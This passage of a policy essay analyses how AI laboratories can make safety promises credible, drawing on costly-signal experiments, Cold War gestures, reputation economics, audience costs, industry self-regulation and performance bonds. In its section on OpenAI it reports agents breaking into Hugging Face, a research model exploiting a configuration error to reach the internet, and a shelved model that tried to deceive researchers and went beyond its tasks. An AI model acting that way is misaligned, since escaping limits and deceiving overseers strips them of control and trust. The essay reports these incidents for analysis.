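Yoder does not claim that reassurance is impossible. His comparison is based on the kinds of signal that scholars have catalogued, and he accepts that only evidence can show how often states use each one.

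### How observers judge different costs

The most direct evidence on how observers respond to the four kinds of cost comes from an experiment about threats. In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online and told them that country X had threatened to go to war unless country Z withdrew from a piece of territory. Each person read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

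| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A sunk cost raised the rating only when it was high. A small one lowered it slightly, though by no more than chance could explain. Tying hands followed the same pattern. Even the highest installment costs were not reliably better than nothing, perhaps because people discount future payments. Only reducible costs helped at both levels. Quek suggests this is because observers find it natural for someone to carry out a threat to get their money back.

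The respondents knew that the scale went up to 10, so they could see that a country that paid 2 had chosen not to pay more. Fearon had conjectured that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve, and Quek reads the results as support for this.

At a cost of zero, the four situations are materially identical, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. The differences must come from the wording alone, so it is safer to compare the numbers along each row than down each column. The experiment also dealt with threats between imaginary countries, and Yoder's argument gives reason to expect promises of restraint to work less well. In earlier games that Quek ran for money, players with strong resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents backed down just as often without the signal as with it.

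### Two Soviet gestures

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, wanted the United States to believe that his government's aims had changed. That summer he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and would not resume if the United States also stopped. He extended the moratorium several times, but Ronald Reagan's administration kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

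Outsiders could largely verify the Soviet halt to nuclear testing. Foreign seismic stations could detect all but the smallest explosions, and in 1986 a group of American scientists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. But the halt was weak evidence of sincerity, because a government that was bluffing could have made the same offer. American officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and so had less need to keep testing. A hostile Soviet government would also have liked the proposed bargain, which would have halted American work on new warheads, and it could have resumed testing whenever it wished. Eighteen months without a test was still a sacrifice for the Soviet military, and Gorbachev may well have been sincere. Washington also had its own reasons to keep testing and might have refused even if it had believed him.

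On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever the West did. It would also disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from those countries. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that Western governments believed this signal because a Soviet Union with aggressive plans would have been unwilling to send it.

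Gorbachev's cuts differed from the testing moratorium mainly in that they would have hurt an insincere government much more than a sincere one. A Soviet Union planning to attack Western Europe would have needed the tank divisions it was disbanding. One that only wanted security lost much less by disbanding them, and it saved money. Gorbachev also asked for nothing in return for the cuts. A successor who disliked them would have needed years to rebuild what he had given up, but could have ended the moratorium with a single test.

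The Soviet economy was in trouble, so even a hostile government might have wanted a smaller army. That weakens the signal, though a hostile government would probably have looked for savings somewhere other than the tanks facing West Germany. By the time of the cuts, observers had also seen other evidence of Soviet sincerity, including the 1987 treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles and the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Even so, the new administration of George H. W. Bush spent months reviewing its policy before it responded.

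### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

To judge a company's gesture by the same standard, an outsider needs to know what the company gave up to make it, who could see it, and whether an insincere company would have made it for other reasons.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its work and halted some training for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In September, it stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

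The September pause lasted only 11 days by OpenAI's count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training restarted on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. A rival that had slowed down in response would have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI resumed training. Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

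The pauses therefore had a real cost, but they are weak evidence of sincerity, because a firm with no interest in safety would also have stopped. Agents that break into other companies invite lawsuits and regulation, and agents that can escape might expose the firm's own secrets. A rival can learn from the pauses that OpenAI will interrupt valuable work after something has gone wrong, but it learns much less about whether OpenAI would hold back a dangerous model that had not yet caused trouble.

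OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was easier to see. The company had planned to launch the model in October and, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, the model reportedly tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

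Customers could see that GPT-6.1 never arrived, but they knew about its planned October release only from press reports. If GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, is the replacement, the delay was about two and a half to seven weeks. Meanwhile, OpenAI was selling other new models, including two launched the week before the news broke.

Yoder's problem of hidden motives is at its worst here. A model that ignores the limits of its task is dangerous, but businesses would also hesitate to buy it, and OpenAI may have been worried about both the danger and the lost sales. A purely commercial firm would probably have shelved the model too, so the decision did little to show that OpenAI would give up profit for safety.

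### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's announcement on 30 November 2026 followed no known incident. Some reports treated several separate measures as one. Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model until January. As Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, and had limited the use of one model inside the company. Finally, it adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research aimed at making later models more capable.

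Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called the six-week delay to pre-training "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a laboratory is three months ahead, six weeks is half of its lead. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The staff moves come closest to showing sincerity, because a firm that wanted only faster progress would lose more by them than a sincere firm would. However, part of the work protects model weights from theft, which any firm would want.

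Investors did not seem to mind the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the shares closed 15.9% higher that day. The announcement can't explain the whole rise, though. The blog techtrenches.dev, written by a software developer and sharply critical of Anthropic, points out that a major index was adding the stock at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy it.

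The 14-day wait looks like a smaller sacrifice, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model and the company loses only the extra help the new one would have given. If the new model would have sped up their work by 10% (an invented figure), the wait would set them back by about a day and a half. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* treats the gap between that and 14 days as a sign of the commercial pressure on the company. The research time Anthropic gives up is a sunk cost, and small sunk costs did not make threats more believable to Quek's respondents. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

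The critics' main complaint is that outsiders can't check any of this. According to techtrenches.dev, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts. The blog accepts that there was a real delay, since the company had already disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone controls the dates that determine the length of the delay. The 14-day wait is no easier to check. Safety and security research is exempt, Anthropic decides which projects qualify, and the blog found no commitment to publish a log of what the new model did during the two weeks. The outside evaluators now working inside the company might be able to judge this, but Anthropic has not said that they will.

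Anthropic also kept releasing products, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes. Techtrenches.dev lists Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of the Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. So the pause delayed future products but left current sales largely unaffected. Delaying the next generation may matter more in the long run, though, because the laboratory that trains first can also use its model first.

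In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues partly from Anthropic's record, writing that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The best example is probably Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June. Amodei has said that the delay used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, gives a more mixed account, in which Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at its own near-term expense, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choices.

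Amodei's theory of how Anthropic improves the industry, which he calls a "Race to the Top", also implies that outsiders can infer less about a company's motives from its responsible practices. In his account, job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in it. He describes similar effects among customers and in the media. If he is right, responsible behaviour benefits the company, which is good for the industry but also gives insincere firms a reason to adopt the same practices. Anthropic had further reasons of this kind in November, when its shares had been on the market for only eleven days and several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with it.

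The delay most likely happened, and Anthropic probably gave something up for it, which makes it better evidence of sincerity than a statement of concern. It doesn't show how much more the company would be willing to give up. Johnson reports that Amodei also suggested Anthropic would not stand alone while competitors passed it, which implies a limit. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that promise has required no sacrifice so far, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out.

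Better evidence may come in January 2027. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay then if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. An extension would use up more of its lead after most of the publicity had passed, perhaps while a competitor was releasing a stronger model, and fewer insincere firms would accept that. Anthropic would have to publish beforehand what it was waiting for, or outsiders could not tell an extension for safety from a training run that was late for ordinary engineering reasons.

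## Putting a reputation at stake

Unlike money already spent, a good reputation can give a laboratory a reason to keep its promise when the time comes, if the laboratory expects to profit from that reputation for years and would lose it by breaking its word. Most promises about AI rest on reputation alone, because a company can stake its name without a contract, a trustee or a law. The lost reputation is part of L in the test p × L > G, but its size is hard to estimate.

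### What future trust has to be worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep a promise that no court can enforce. In their model, managers care only about wealth, and firms promise high quality to customers who cannot judge it until they have paid. Customers share all their information with one another at no cost, so a firm that cheats one of them can never again sell any of them a product they must take on trust.

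Even such perfect gossip does not guarantee honesty. Under perfect competition the price falls to the cost of production, and an honest firm earns no more on future sales than its resources could earn elsewhere. It has nothing to lose by cheating, so it cheats. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality. Klein and Leffler concluded that a firm will keep its word only if its price is far enough above the costs it could recover by closing down. The discounted future profits it would lose must exceed the one-time gain from cheating. They found an early version of the idea in Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because people trusted them with precious metals.

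For the invented laboratory, let v be what trust is worth in a year, from customers who pay more for a supplier they believe and researchers who accept lower salaries to work there. Let δ be the discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar that will arrive in a year. If everyone is certain to see a breach, and trust never returns, the laboratory loses v every year from next year onwards. It will keep its promise when

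G < δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv / (1 − δ).

Suppose trust is worth 0.3 billion dollars a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, future trust is worth 2.7 billion today, more than the 2 billion the laboratory would gain by starting its run early, so it keeps its promise. With a discount factor of 0.85, future trust is worth only 1.7 billion, and the laboratory breaks its promise. The laboratory's choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.87. Two laboratories with the same customers and the same promise could therefore behave differently because one is short of cash or its managers expect to leave soon.

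These calculations assume that a broken promise is always detected. If the chance of detection is 25%, the trust at stake must be worth more than 8 billion, or about 0.89 billion a year at a discount factor of 0.9. Klein and Leffler add that breaking a promise is more profitable when customers forget the cheating or new customers never heard of it.

An AI laboratory in a price war has little to lose from a breach, because its customers pay nothing extra for trustworthiness. Money spent on building a name affects the test, unlike money spent on a testing centre, because the name earns only while customers believe it and a breach would destroy it. The advertising cost is sunk, so L should count only what the name would earn in future.

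### A race with a finish line

The calculation above adds up the value of being trusted over an unlimited future. But many people in AI think the AI race will end when one developer's systems become so capable that the others can't catch up. A developer that believes this will give less weight to its reputation after that point.

If the invented laboratory expects the race to end in five years and trust to be worthless afterwards, the trust it would lose is worth 1.1 billion dollars today, down from 2.7 billion. It would have to expect at least 13 more years of racing for its reputation to outweigh the 2 billion it could gain by breaking its promise. An uncertain ending also matters, because a 10% chance each year that the race will end lowers the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81 and the value of trust to 1.3 billion. If the yearly chance is above about 3.4%, breaking the promise is more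 profitable than keeping it.

Reputation gives people less reason to keep promises when they know the date their dealings will end than when that date is uncertain. In the last year, nobody has any future trust to protect, so nobody expects promises to hold. Being trusted is then worth nothing that year, which removes the reason to be honest the year before, and so on back to the present. An uncertain end date stops this unravelling because there may always be another year.

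The end of the race can also shift power. If starting early were worth $20 billion because it might decide the race, trust would have to bring in more than $2.2 billion a year to outweigh it, even if that income had no foreseeable end.

A promise backed by reputation can lose credibility even if no breakthrough ever makes reputation worthless. The winner of the race might still need customers, staff and a tolerant government, and then its reputation would keep its value. But rivals will judge the promise by what they think the laboratory believes. If its chief executive tells investors that the decisive breakthrough is three years away, rivals can infer that the company expects a broken promise to embarrass it for only three years.

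### Whether the public punishes broken words

Political leaders stake their reputations too, and scholars of international relations have argued for three decades about whether this binds them. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis between two states as a war of attrition, in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, the loss of support when the public sees its leader retreat. This cost grows as the public confrontation continues. By raising it, a leader can show an adversary how much the dispute matters, and may even become committed to fighting over something that did not seem worth a war at the start. Fearon expected democracies to benefit most, since their publics can hold a leader to account.

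*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) used experiments in opinion surveys to provide the first direct evidence that leaders lose public approval when they don't carry out a threat. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour, and about an American president who had either said the United States would stay out or threatened to intervene. The United States stayed out in both versions, but respondents disapproved more of the president who had made the threat. The effect held across a wide range of conditions and grew with the level of escalation.

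A laboratory that breaks a promise to wait is more like a leader who promises not to act and then acts than one who makes a threat and then drops it. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested both cases on about 2,200 people. The president lost support for dropping a threat and also for entering a war he had promised to stay out of, but he lost less for entering the war. Some respondents also read that new information had changed his mind. This reduced the loss of support in both cases, but by less when he had broken a promise of restraint. The public may therefore be fairly lenient towards a broken promise of restraint but less receptive to an excuse for it. The comparison with AI is loose, since these respondents were judging a war.

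Audience costs make a promise or threat believable only if the other side can see them. For *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026), Takei, Moon and Imada asked 1,404 Americans in October 2025 about a foreign leader in a dispute over an American military base. When the leader had threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, respondents expected his approval at home to be 28.6 percentage points lower than if he had made no threat. The expected drop was 27.1 points in a democracy and 30 in a dictatorship, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment therefore gives no support to the idea that democracies can commit themselves more convincingly than dictatorships.

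Studies of real crises have found much less evidence of audience costs. Snyder and Borghard (*The Cost of Empty Threats*, 2011) looked for them in crises since 1945, including the Suez crisis, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They give four reasons. Leaders avoid threats that leave them no way out. Publics care more about the results of a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said. Publics also care about national honour whether or not the leader has made a threat. And authoritarian governments that receive threats do not reason about democratic politics as the theory supposes. When leaders do retreat, they can usually argue that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that some minor measure, such as boycotting an Olympic Games, fulfilled the threat.

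The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012. According to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*, his study of a dozen great-power crises found no evidence of audience costs. Takei and colleagues cite his evidence that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, did not seriously consider American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis. This is a problem for the theory because Fearon had used President Kennedy's televised speech in that crisis as an example.

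The historical record may understate the effect of audience costs. A leader who would be punished heavily for an empty threat will avoid making one, so there are no retreats to study where audience costs work best. Experiments avoid this problem, but they ask people to judge an imaginary president with no other record, minutes after reading about him. People probably do notice inconsistency, and punish it seriously when they also dislike the outcome. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that favoured peace punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. By the same logic, the people most likely to punish an AI lab for breaking a promise to wait are those who wanted it to wait.

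### Responsible Care

The chemical industry once tried to stake its firms' shared reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, a decade in which a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless firms also hurt the reputations of careful ones.

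In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing their waste, but each firm set its own targets. Each also graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could revoke a persistent offender's membership, though one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements by the time King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000.

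King and Lenox used emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry. Firms were more likely to be members if they were large, had well-known names, concentrated on chemicals or polluted more than similar firms.

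Membership did not make firms improve faster. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but progress sped up mainly outside the programme. In one of King and Lenox's estimates, the yearly rate of improvement after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. In some tests, members improved more slowly than other firms relative to their sectors. This gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it did not help members cut emissions.

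A pledge without sanctions suits poor performers because joining helps protect them from outside pressure. A dirty firm is more likely than a clean one to face lawsuits, campaigners and inspectors, and membership lets it present itself as following accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen, since firms that would otherwise have responded to pressure in different ways all display the same membership. If firms can join without changing their behaviour, membership does not show which of them are sincere, and it may appeal more to those that are not.

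The association had existed since 1872, so most of the members in 1990 had not joined for the sake of Responsible Care. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were somewhat dirtier than those that stayed out, but King and Lenox found no rush of polluters to join. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look worse than they were. The statistical models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement.

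From 2005 the programme required members to be certified by an outside body. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on average. One likely reason is that the codes governed how firms managed pollution but did not limit their emissions, so a firm could pass its audit and pollute as much as before.

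### Four AI promises that slipped

AI companies have broken or revised enough promises for outsiders to see how much this has hurt them. Individual cases show this better than the scores on the White House commitments, which mainly reflect what companies disclosed.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20%. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups. In August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the pledge as at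 least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what OpenAI had said all along.

The new version covered a much wider purpose, so ordinary product testing might count toward it. Even the original promise was hard to test, because its four years would not end until July 2027 and outsiders had no accounts of how OpenAI divided its chips. The harm to OpenAI was almost entirely the loss of staff. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever founded a competitor. Investors seemed untroubled. A share sale early in 2024 had valued OpenAI at about 86 billion dollars, and a funding round that October valued it at 157 billion.

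Google made a clearer promise in 2018. After employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. Two of its senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead in developing it, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

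Human rights groups and some employees objected. The Financial Times reported that about 300 staff at Google DeepMind in London sought to join a trade union, partly because of the change. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about 7% the next day, but Alphabet had just reported disappointing cloud revenue and a large increase in spending. Nothing suggests that the dropped promise mattered much to investors. There was also no breach to detect, because Google announced the new principles openly and the 2018 text contained no terms for changing it.

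At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The number of signatories later rose to 20. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, including xAI, whose document was still a draft. Most of the remaining signatories gave no public reason for not publishing one, and there is little sign that they lost anything as a result.

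A company that had published a framework could also face complaints. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises because it had not published details of its safety testing when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments. Signatories that had published nothing drew less attention, which weakens the incentive to make precise promises. As in Responsible Care, each company set its own thresholds and nobody could expel a company that fell behind.

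Anthropic made the most demanding promise. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that policy, and Semafor and Transformer reported that the new one dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic would no longer hold back alone if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. The stated reasons were that a unilateral pause would let less careful developers set the pace and that, as Holden Karnofsky had argued, the old pledge put pressure on staff to deny that a model was dangerous.

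Critics said that Anthropic had abandoned the promise that set it apart. Yet seven months later, the company was preparing a stock-market flotation that many expected to be the largest ever, seeking $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*).

Nobody can know what these companies would have been worth had they kept their promises, so the financial evidence is weak. Still, none of the four cases shows a loss of customers or investors as large as the test requires. The visible penalty came from employees, mostly at OpenAI.

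Outsiders' general distrust of the industry may be one reason. Klein and Leffler assumed that customers know which firm cheated them. When people group all the firms together, as Americans did with chemical companies, a firm gains little by keeping its word and has little to lose by breaking it. Olson describes critics who suspect the leading laboratories of supporting a slowdown to preserve their own lead. One investor, Gavin Baker, granted that Amodei was surely sincere about the regulation he had proposed, but added that it would be good for Anthropic's business. If an audience attributes restraint to self-interest, v is close to zero even for a company that has never broken a promise.

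### The defence of revising a bad promise

Companies defend changing their promises by arguing that a responsible organisation corrects a promise once it learns that the promise does harm. This is often right, for example when a promised test has become so easy that every model passes it. Companies would also be reluctant to write ambitious policies if they could never improve them. Revising a promise openly also reduces a company's legal risk under laws against deceptive statements.

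But a good reason for changing a promise doesn't make up for what people lost by relying on it. Rivals that slowed down because of Anthropic's pledge could not recover that time when the pledge disappeared. And a laboratory that can always revise its promise without losing anything has staked nothing on it, even if every revision is sensible.

Audiences should judge a reason for dropping a promise by whether it is new. Competition from less careful developers was easy to foresee in 2023, and without it the pledge to pause would have had little point. Anthropic could fairly reply that it had expected governments or rivals to adopt similar rules, and they had not. Google's case is similar. The international situation had changed a great deal between 2018 and 2025, but a promise not to build weapons is mainly useful when governments want to buy them. An audience should expect a time-inconsistent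 promiser to argue that its promise has become hard to keep.

The timing of a change also helps show whether a company is correcting a mistake or escaping a commitment. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic had no model that its old policy would have stopped when it changed the policy. That is in its favour, although outsiders could not have checked. OpenAI, by contrast, explained its narrower reading of its framework on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. A company that wants people to believe it is correcting a mistake should change its policy before the policy constrains it, and give its rivals notice.

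### Employees as the audience

Employees have some advantages over customers and voters in judging a laboratory's promises. They can often see a breach and understand what it means, and the company can't easily replace the best of them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that staff would notice an early start to the training run, and that the resulting resignations would cost the invented laboratory 1 billion dollars in lost work and recruitment. The expected loss is 0.8 billion dollars, or two-fifths of what the laboratory would gain by breaking its promise.

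Employees can influence what a company promises, as Google's did in 2018. Several thousand signed a letter against a Pentagon project, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and wrote the AI principles that it kept for nearly seven years. The employees wanted the promise for its own sake, and they could punish a breach because companies were competing hard for their skills.

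Recruitment extends this power to people outside the company, if candidates do as Amodei asks and tell rivals which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi, likes the mechanism but worries that it may mislead. Anthropic selects for people who fit its culture, so candidates have reason to praise its practices, and rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care about them. The value of v should reflect how willing recruits really are to walk away, and a polite explanation to a rejected employer is weak evidence of that.

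Resignations often fail to punish the company. The researchers who leave over a broken safety promise are the ones who cared about it most, so the breach itself leaves behind a staff that is less likely to object next time. Departures may even make things easier for managers if the researchers who leave had been competing with product teams for computing power. OpenAI broke up Leike and Sutskever's team soon after they left. Departures hurt the company more if the researchers join a competitor, as Leike did.

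Employees also own shares, and what they push a company to do may differ from what it promised the public. The strongest display of staff power in the industry came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. The employees had overruled the body whose job was to hold the company to its mission. Many of them no doubt trusted Altman more than the board, but a sale of their shares was also pending, and its value depended on the company's survival.

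Employees' shares can weaken the sanction by giving them a financial reason not to protest. Suppose the invented laboratory is worth 100 billion dollars and an employee owns shares worth 5 million. If breaking the promise added 2 billion dollars to the laboratory's value, her shares would gain 100,000 dollars. That alone might not silence her. But she would also lose 3 million dollars by resigning in protest, because she has further shares that she will receive only if she stays for the next few years.

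Employees who speak out can lose even more. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the terms. The following month 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing so. Employees who see a company break a promise but are not allowed to describe it can punish the company only by resigning, and outsiders may not learn why they left.

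A laboratory could make it easier for employees to leave over a broken promise by adding a term to their contracts. Anyone who resigned after a named assessor found a breach would keep the shares they would otherwise forfeit, and would be free to say why they left. If 300 researchers each held 3 million dollars in such shares, a breach that drove them all out would cost the laboratory 900 million dollars in shares it would normally take back, plus the cost of replacing them. Rivals could read the clause and estimate this cost themselves.

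## Posting money that is lost on breach

A laboratory whose reputation isn't valuable enough to make its promise believable can put up money instead. It places a sum, called a performance bond, with a third party, and gets the money back if it keeps the promise but loses it otherwise. In Quek's classification, this is a reducible cost. Construction firms have long posted such bonds to assure clients that they will finish a building. Rivals can read the size of a bond in the contract, but they can only guess what a reputation is worth.

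The contract has to specify who holds the money, what event causes its loss, who decides whether that event has happened, and who then receives the money. For the invented laboratory, a bank might hold the money in escrow, an account that neither side can draw on alone. The laboratory would lose the money if it started a run above a stated size before meeting its safety conditions. Arbitrators would decide whether it had done so, and if it had, the bank would pay the recipients named in the contract.

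A hostage can serve the same purpose as posted money. Rulers once secured treaties by sending their children to live at each other's courts. Williamson (1983) applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments*. A supplier that builds a factory to make parts for a single customer risks being exploited by that customer. The customer can reassure the supplier by making an investment of its own that would lose its value if the trade ended. Williamson distinguished these commitments, which partners make to protect a relationship, from threats, which one side makes alone to gain an advantage. A hostage can also compensate the injured side, and a partner who plans to cheat will be reluctant to hand one over.

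### What a bond costs to hold

If the bond is the only penalty the laboratory faces and the chance of detection is 25%, the bond must, as before, exceed 8 billion dollars. An honest laboratory will get this money back but cannot use it in the meantime. If borrowing the money costs 5% a year more than the escrow account pays in interest, an 8 billion dollar bond costs the laboratory 400 million dollars a year. The yearly cost is r × G / p, where r is the 5% difference in rates, so it falls as detection improves.

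| Chance of detection | Bond must exceed | Yearly carrying cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 billion dollars | 2 billion dollars |
| 25% | 8 billion | 400 million |
| 50% | 4 billion | 200 million |
| 80% | 2.5 billion | 125 million |

Raising the chance of detection from 25% to 80% saves 275 million dollars a year in carrying costs on the bond. That would pay for 550 full-time inspectors at an illustrative 500,000 dollars each, probably far more than anyone needs to watch one company's training runs. Better checking is therefore cheaper than a bigger bond, at least until detection is good, since going from 50% to 80% saves only 75 million. If the chance of detection is 5%, a single year's carrying cost equals all the laboratory could gain by cheating, so hardly any company would agree to the bond.

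Checking also matters because inspectors make mistakes. Let f be the chance that an honest laboratory loses its bond, B, through a false finding. Keeping the promise then costs f × B on average, and breaking it brings in G − p × B, so the laboratory will keep its promise only when

(p − f) × B > G.

If p is 25% and f is 5%, the bond must exceed 10 billion dollars, and an honest laboratory can expect to lose half a billion dollars to errors. That expected loss should worry the laboratory more than the interest.

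### Nobody can lose more than they own

A court could in theory impose an 8-billion-dollar penalty after the breach, which would save the laboratory the carrying cost of posting the money in advance. But a company can't pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis of this limit. In one of its examples, someone with 30,000 dollars treats a liability of 100,000 the same as one of 30,000, because either would take everything. In a larger example, an electricity company with 100 million dollars in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because the company can lose only its 100 million.

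His model also shows how much care such a company will take. Let x be the cost of its precautions, q(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the harm it would cause. Society does best if the company minimises x + q(x) × H. But a company whose assets A are less than H will in effect minimise x + q(x) × A. The smaller A is, the less care it takes, and below some level it takes none.

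That result assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell found that a negligence rule works better on companies with limited assets, since proper care frees them from liability altogether. Likewise, a laboratory should lose its whole bond if it starts early and none of it if it waits, because a bond it could lose through bad luck gives it less reason to behave well.

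A fine deters the hypothetical laboratory only if p × min(L, A) > G, where p is the chance of detection, L is the fine, A is what the laboratory is worth, and G is what it gains from a breach. If it is worth 5 billion dollars and would gain 2 billion, no fine will deter it unless the chance of detection exceeds 40%. A bond removes doubt about whether the money will be there, but it cannot take more than the laboratory is worth either.

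Shavell objected that a government rule barring companies without enough assets would also exclude firms that could pay for the risk they create. A chemical plant might cause several million dollars of harm in the worst case but only $100,000 on average, and an owner able to pay the $100,000 may be worth letting in. Shavell repeats the objection in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). In AI, an asset rule would also favour the largest companies, whose restraint matters most to everyone else.

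### How coal companies guaranteed their own promises

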